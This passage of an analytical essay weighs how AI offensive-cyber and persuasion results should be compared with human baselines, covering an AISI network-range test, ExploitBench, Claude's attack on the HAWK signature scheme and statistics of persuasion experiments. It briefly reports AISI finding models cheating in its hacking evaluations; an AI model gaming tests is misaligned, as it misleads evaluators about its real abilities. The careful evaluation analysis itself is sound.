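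An error in the network's configuration also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems directly, when AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first. Although they had no passwords, their starting point resembled that of an intruder who is already inside, which AISI calls "assumed compromise". The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

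AISI's review missed the error. If AISI had first paid a few professional testers to attack the range, they might have found the mistake, and AISI would also have had a human baseline. Unintended shortcuts are a common problem in these tests. In July, AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

The larger limit is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an attack and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked a Windows security feature that wouldn't run properly in the simulation. AISI tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the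 simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The missing human baseline hardly matters for some decisions, such as how a company should restrict a model. OpenAI classifies a model as a "Critical" hacking risk if it can attack well-protected systems in specified ways without human help, whether or not people can do the same. AISI considers the Zero Energy result consistent with OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6.2 Astra in that category.

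### Known flaws and new ones

Comparing an AI's results with the human record might reveal an ability that experts lack, but only if the AI finds something new. ExploitBench, a widely used hacking test, gives a model a known flaw and measures whether the model can develop a working attack from it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Someone had already discovered every flaw on the test, so even a perfect score can't show that the model finds flaws people can't.

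GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have done worse on this version because it had learned from published material about the older flaws, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing human experts on both versions would help, because if they also did much worse on the new one, its flaws would probably be harder.

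SecurityWeek reports that the model also found two previously unknown flaws during an evaluation on recently disclosed ones. Those two discoveries added to what people had already found, but how impressive they are depends on how many capable people had examined the same software, and for how long.

### Two years of review and 60 hours of Claude

The strongest case for the human record as a baseline comes from cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, which could break many signatures now in use. It had survived two years of expert review when, on July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack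 that effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

Cryptographers usually measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. A drop from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$, which is about 18 billion billion times less. No one had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no users at risk. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack, so their decision is good evidence that the attack works.

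HAWK's reviewers had been looking for attacks like this one. A standards process invites specialists to attack each candidate before anyone relies on it, and breaking one can make a cryptographer's reputation. Because HAWK wasn't in use, anyone who found the attack had little to gain by keeping it secret, so if no one published it, probably no one had found it.

The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, or roughly $1,700 an hour. That is nearly 30 times the hourly cost of the more expensive version of ARTEMIS, the system that competed with professional testers on a university network, so the 60 hours may represent many processes running at once. At $60 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about 1,700 hours of human work, or most of a working year, though specialist cryptographers cost more. Comparing 60 hours with two years exaggerates the difference in effort, because the reviewers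 did not work full-time on HAWK for two years and Claude probably did more than 60 hours of work.

The researcher's contribution also complicates the comparison, because a person who chooses a promising target and recognizes when an idea is worth pursuing has done part of the work. One researcher with Claude found an attack that the reviewers hadn't, but we can't tell from this result how far Claude would have got alone, or whether the researcher could have found the attack without it.

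People have also broken schemes that other experts had studied for years. In 2022, the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate in the US effort to choose quantum-resistant standards, after it had reached the fourth round of review. They had an insight that other specialists had missed, but no one concluded that they were superhuman. Finding HAWK's weakness may have taken a similar insight.

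The HAWK result is therefore strong evidence that a person with Claude can do research at the level of leading cryptographers, but weaker evidence that Claude can exceed the best of them. A single discovery can show that an AI beat everyone who tried a problem, which is close to beating the best person on that problem, but the same people might still do better on most others.

### Old bugs and small models

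Finding a decades-old software flaw doesn't necessarily show that a model has beaten a strong human effort, because the flaw's age measures how long people could have found it, not how long they spent looking. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it credited the model with discovering flaws that had survived for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. HAWK's two years of organized review may have involved more expert attention than some files receive in 27 years.

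The security company AISLE tested how much skill the discoveries required. It gave small, cheap models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, and they recovered much of the same analysis. If a model far weaker than Mythos can recognize a flaw when shown the right piece of code, an expert reading it with the same care could probably recognize the flaw too. On this view, the flaw survived because nobody had read the code closely enough.

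However, AISLE's test left out much of the work. Mythos had to find the flawed code in a large program, while AISLE gave the small models the relevant part. Suppose a program has 20,000 sections and one serious flaw, and a small model flags 90% of flawed sections but also 5% of sound ones. It will probably flag the real flaw, along with about 1,000 sound sections. If an expert needs half an hour to check each one, finding the real flaw could take about 500 hours. In a test on the flawed section alone, the model would have a 90% chance of success, and its false alarms would not be counted.

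ARTEMIS had the same difficulty on the university network, where it needed hints to find some of the flaws. The small models' success therefore doesn't show that they could have replaced Mythos. To do that, they would also have to search whole programs without raising so many false alarms that the real flaws are hard to pick out.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their side of the argument. Anthropic sells access to its models, and AISLE sells a flaw-finding system whose value depends partly on the software around the model. Their claims could also both be true. Mythos may have been much better than small models at searching large programs, even if any competent expert would have spotted many of the same flaws when shown the relevant code. In that case, its advantage over people was mostly that it could keep searching for longer. It would still be dangerous, because an attacker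 can exploit a flaw that experts overlooked just as well as one they couldn't have understood.

### How much searching the record represents

The value of the human record depends on the amount of effort behind it. As a simple model, suppose that experts who examine a system find a particular flaw at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour of work. The chance that they miss it for $H$ hours is

$$P(\text{missed})=e^{-\lambda H}$$

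If experts have missed the flaw, $\lambda$ is at most about $3/H$ with 95% confidence, because $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. The average time an expert would need to find the flaw is therefore at least about a third of the time experts have already spent.

If reviewers had spent 6,000 hours attacking HAWK, an expert would need at least 2,000 hours on average to find the weakness, only slightly more than the 1,700 hours that $100,000 would buy at $60 an hour. If they had spent 60,000 hours, an expert would need at least 20,000, and Claude's advantage would be very large. For a neglected piece of software that experts had examined for a total of 30 hours, the lower limit is 10 hours, so even a 27-year-old flaw might take a professional a little over a working day. The published accounts don't give the total hours people had spent looking, so nobody can say which of these cases is closest to the truth.

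The model also wrongly treats experts as interchangeable. If most reviewers learned the same methods, another thousand hours of their work may add little, while one person from a different field could find the flaw in a day. An AI that has read widely in both fields might have the same advantage. Its discovery would then show a gap in the reviewers' knowledge, but not that the flaw was beyond every human.

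An AI's discovery of a flaw that people missed is good evidence of superhuman skill if many qualified people had looked for that kind of flaw in that system, had strong reasons to succeed and would have reported it. The evidence is stronger if experts still can't find the flaw after being shown roughly where it is, since that rules out their having just looked in the wrong place. The attack on HAWK meets most of the first standard. No one appears to have checked the second, and now that the attack is public it would be difficult to find cryptographers who don't know about it.

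The OpenBSD flaw is a more doubtful case. The project is known for its focus on security, so its code has probably had more scrutiny than most old software. But anyone who finds a flaw can sell it or use it instead of reporting it. A criminal or an intelligence agency may have known about an old bug for years before an AI found it, so the public record can make human hackers look less capable than they are.

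The comparison should also count the AI's failures. If a model examines 100 cryptographic schemes at $100,000 each and breaks one, the discovery cost $10 million, which could pay for a large team of specialists for years. A developer that announces only the success makes its model look far more efficient than it was. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the targets in advance, publishing every result, and giving a group of experts the same targets and an equal budget.

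## How far the best humans stand above the rest

The choice of human baseline changes the verdict on an AI when people's skill varies widely compared with the AI's lead over the average person. If skill follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the AI leads the average person by $L$, the share of people who are better than the AI is

$$1-\Phi(L/s)$$

Suppose that persuasive skill is normally distributed across people with standard deviation $s$, and that an AI shifts listeners by 5 points more than the average person does. If $s$ is 1 point, only about one person in 3.5 million is more persuasive than the AI, so the AI would beat almost any comparison group. If $s$ is 3 points, about one person in 21 is more persuasive, and the AI could win or lose against a few talented people. Experiments usually measure the AI's lead over the average person fairly well, but they measure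 $s$ badly.

### The chance of including someone exceptional

A random sample of $n$ people includes at least one from the top 0.1% with probability

$$1-0.999^{n}$$

The chance that a group includes at least one person who is one in a thousand at persuasion is about 12% for the 132 random laypeople whom Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and 68% for the 1,154 people who entered their persuasion tournament. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 people. For a one-in-a-million persuader, it would take about 3 million.

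Recruiting from a promising group greatly reduces the sample needed to find an exceptional persuader. If one experienced fundraiser in 50 were as persuasive as the top 0.1% of the public, a random sample of 150 fundraisers would have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. A random sample of the public would need about 3,000 people for the same chance.

Pay also affects who takes part. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's payments to outsiders who report security flaws. After Google raised its rewards by up to 200% in July 2024, the total number of new researchers didn't increase, but a few highly productive ones joined. An evaluator who offers ordinary rates may miss the best people, even if many others sign up.

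### Why winners look better than they are

Even if the sample includes an exceptional persuader, researchers may not be able to identify them. Each person's score reflects both skill and luck, and the top scorer in a large group has usually had good luck.

Judging from the published intervals, results in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points between conversations. Each elite debater held about 18 conversations before coaching, so a debater's average had a standard error of about $20/\sqrt{18}\approx 4.7$ points. Even if all 56 debaters had been equally skilled, the luckiest would have scored about 11 points above the group's average of 8.3 and appeared to beat the AI easily.

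Statisticians correct for this with shrinkage, which pulls each person's score toward the group average, and pulls harder when the score is less reliable:

$$\hat\theta_i=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}\,(\bar x_i-\mu)$$

Here $\bar x_i$ is the person's average over $m$ conversations, $\mu$ is the group average, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true skill within the group, and $\sigma$ is the variation between conversations. Take a debater who scores 10 points above the group average. If $\tau$ is 2 points and $\sigma$ is 20, the corrected estimate after 18 conversations is 1.5 points above average. If the debater still had a 10-point lead after 400 conversations, the estimate would be 8 points.

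The covert Reddit experiment by the Zurich researchers ranked its AI against users' scores without correcting them for luck. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that about 0.6% of users, and 1.8% of those it classed as experts, changed posters' minds more often than the AI that tailored its comments. The ranking left out anyone with fewer than 30 comments, which removed the most extreme flukes. But a user whose true success rate is 10% has a 7% chance of at least six successes in 30 comments, enough to pass the AI's 18%. Some of the users ahead of the AI were therefore probably lucky, and shrinkage would have moved the AI further up the ranking.

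### The 318 estimates

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each persuader in their first two experiments. The 275 people produced 318 estimates because 43 debaters were measured both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

These estimates are shrunk toward the group average, so they are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. The highest is barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7. Each debater had about 25 conversations, and there was little sign of differences within the group, so the method would have given even a brilliant debater an estimate close to that average.

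The researchers also repeated the analysis without shrinkage, and three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. Chance alone should have produced only about one such result, since most persuaders were well below the AI. The researchers give a figure of about 16, which would be right only if every persuader exactly matched the AI. Three is more than expected but too few to show that anyone beat the AI, and the strongest result (p = 0.010) is unremarkable among 318 tests.

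However, the test could easily have missed a debater who was better than the AI. With 18 conversations, a debater who was truly 4 points better would have had only about a one-in-five chance of a significant result. The experiments show that people this good are rare among the persuaders tested, but don't rule them out.

### From 56 debaters to the best human

Hackenburg and colleagues also used each group's estimated distribution to predict how often a new member would beat the AI. The probability was highest for the selected laypeople, at 0.09%. That is negligible for a campaign hiring a few people, but it amounts to about 900 people in a million. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of the tournament's entrants, so a million of them would correspond to about ten million ordinary adults.

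The 0.09% implies that skill among the selected laypeople has a standard deviation of about 2 points. For the elite debaters, the model found no differences beyond luck, so its estimate of the standard deviation was zero. The researchers substituted 0.7 points, a figure pooled across the groups. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of a million such debaters would be expected near

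$$8.3+4.86\times 0.7\approx 11.7\text{ points}$$

which is below the AI's 13.9. A modest change in the assumed spread reverses the result:

| Assumed standard deviation | Best of 56 debaters | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| 1.2 points | 11.1 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| 2 points | 12.9 | 14.8 | 18.0 |

The table and the figure of 900 in a million are rough extrapolations, not findings of the study. They assume the normal curve holds far beyond the people tested, which nobody has checked. The column for 1,000 debaters is the most realistic, since there are far fewer than a million debaters of this standard.

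If the true standard deviation between debaters is above about 1.15 points, the best of a million people would outperform the AI, but the data are insufficient to tell whether it is. Even if the true standard deviation were 2 points, an experiment of this size would produce an estimate of zero about one time in five. Reliably distinguishing a standard deviation of 0.7 from one of 1.2 would take around 400 conversations per debater, or more than 22,000 in total, and all four experiments together had fewer than 19,000.

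In new conversations, the laypeople selected through the tournament were 2.5 points more persuasive than randomly chosen ones. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If selection explained the whole gain, skill among ordinary people would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, or more if the tournament sometimes picked the wrong people. But the selected group also had more practice and better pay, which probably explain some of the gain.

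Elite debaters should differ less from one another than the public does, because competition has removed the weaker ones. Removing them cuts off the bottom of the distribution and leaves a long upper tail, so a normal curve fits poorly. The best of 1,000 people from the top tenth of a normal distribution is about 5.1 of that group's own standard deviations above its average, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000 people from the whole distribution. Even so, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the best of 1,000 debaters would reach only about 11.9 points.

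Most of the AI's lead over champions came from the length and speed of its messages, which no human can match. An exceptional person would have to make up the difference through the quality of a few short messages. The AI therefore seems more likely than not to beat the best human at live text chat too, but the individual estimates don't prove it.

### The spread among hackers

In hacking, large differences between people were obvious well before AI could help. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2022) report in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* that 46,052 teams registered for the 2019 picoCTF contest and 18,201 solved at least one challenge. Only 13 teams solved all 124, about one in 1,400 of those that solved any.

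Later contests had a similar gap. In the records that Kearns and colleagues analyzed, teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71% and 92% of picoCTF's hard challenges each year from 2021 to 2025, while the field as a whole solved about 5% to 7%.

An AI can far outperform the average hacker and still be behind the best. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, AI teams in the NeuroGrid contest had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams overall, but the best human team beat the best AI team. Using elite humans as the baseline reversed the result in this contest, but only reduced the AI's lead in the persuasion experiments.

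Some of this contrast comes from how performance is measured in the two fields. Almost everyone has practice at arguing, while a person who has never studied hacking may solve no puzzles at all, which makes the typical hacking score very low. Contest organizers also choose puzzles that separate the entrants, and easier puzzles would make the entrants look more equal. The hacking figures are for teams, and the top five teams in the 2019 contest divided the work among specialists.

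### Counting bugs

The number of bugs found varies even more among individual bug hunters. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) covers 703 people who reported nearly 160,000 website flaws through a volunteer platform. The median person reported 10 flaws and the most productive reported more than 23,000. About 19% reported just one.

Paid programs show a milder version of the same pattern. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses data from Facebook's program and 61 programs on HackerOne. The 7% of participants with ten or more paid reports earned 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total. The 13 people in the top 1% of the two datasets averaged about 33 bounties each. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, argues for hiring consultants instead of offering bounties, but the counts come from separate academic research.

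These totals depend on time and tools as well as skill. Nobody finds 23,000 flaws by hand, and Ruohonen and Allodi attribute much of the inequality to automated scanners. Building a good scanner takes skill, but someone who runs one for a year and finds 2,300 times as many flaws as the median participant isn't 2,300 times as skilled.

Researchers have similarly disagreed about job performance in general. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law, in which extreme performers are far more common than under a normal curve. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. Spain, Credé and colleagues, in *Is individual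 job performance distributed according to a power law?*, also argued that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

The critics have a good point about at least the largest dataset. It counted each researcher's papers in leading journals and included only researchers with at least one. Most probably had close to that minimum, so the counts could not have formed a bell curve, however ability was distributed.

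Any estimate of the best human depends heavily on the shape of the tail. Under a normal distribution, the best of a million people is only 1.5 times as far above the average as the best of a thousand. Under a power law in which the share of people above a score $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, the best of a million typically scores about 32 times as high as the best of a thousand. For the volunteer platform, Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal curve, whose tail is between these two, fitted slightly better than a power law. If hacking skill has a similar tail, we can learn little about the best hackers in the world by testing a few hundred.

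There may also be no single best hacker. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one HackerOne program. They explain that people have different skills and ways of thinking, so one person finds what others miss. An AI could therefore find more flaws in total than any individual hacker and still miss some that an ordinary hacker would spot.

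### Finding the top of each field

To find the best persuaders, researchers should test fewer people for longer. If skill has a standard deviation of 2 points and each entrant holds eight conversations, close to the tournament's average, someone who barely ranks in the top 0.1% would have about a one-in-three chance of making a single cut to the top tenth. The actual tournament was more reliable because people who advanced held more conversations, but it could still have eliminated its best entrant early.

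Researchers could instead divide the tournament's 9,475 conversations among 20 people, about 470 each. They could choose salespeople, fundraisers and negotiators with outstanding records, along with the best debaters and laypeople from earlier experiments. Each person would need about 110 hours, and the standard error would fall to 0.9 points, small enough to detect anyone 4 points better than the AI. The winner would then need another test with new listeners, because luck probably raised the winning score a little.

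Hacking needs less screening, because years of public contests have identified many of the strongest people. Researchers could invite repeated winners, pay them enough to come, and score them on new puzzles without AI help. Some of the puzzles should be too hard for anyone to finish, because if several teams get perfect scores, as the top 50 picoCTF teams did in 2026, researchers can't tell how far the best team is ahead of the others. Entrants should compete individually as well as in teams, so that researchers can compare the AI's result with both.

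To measure how well humans find flaws in real software, researchers could give several experts the same program and count every flaw that any of them found. That total would set a higher standard than the best single expert's count, and the results would show which flaws only one expert noticed.
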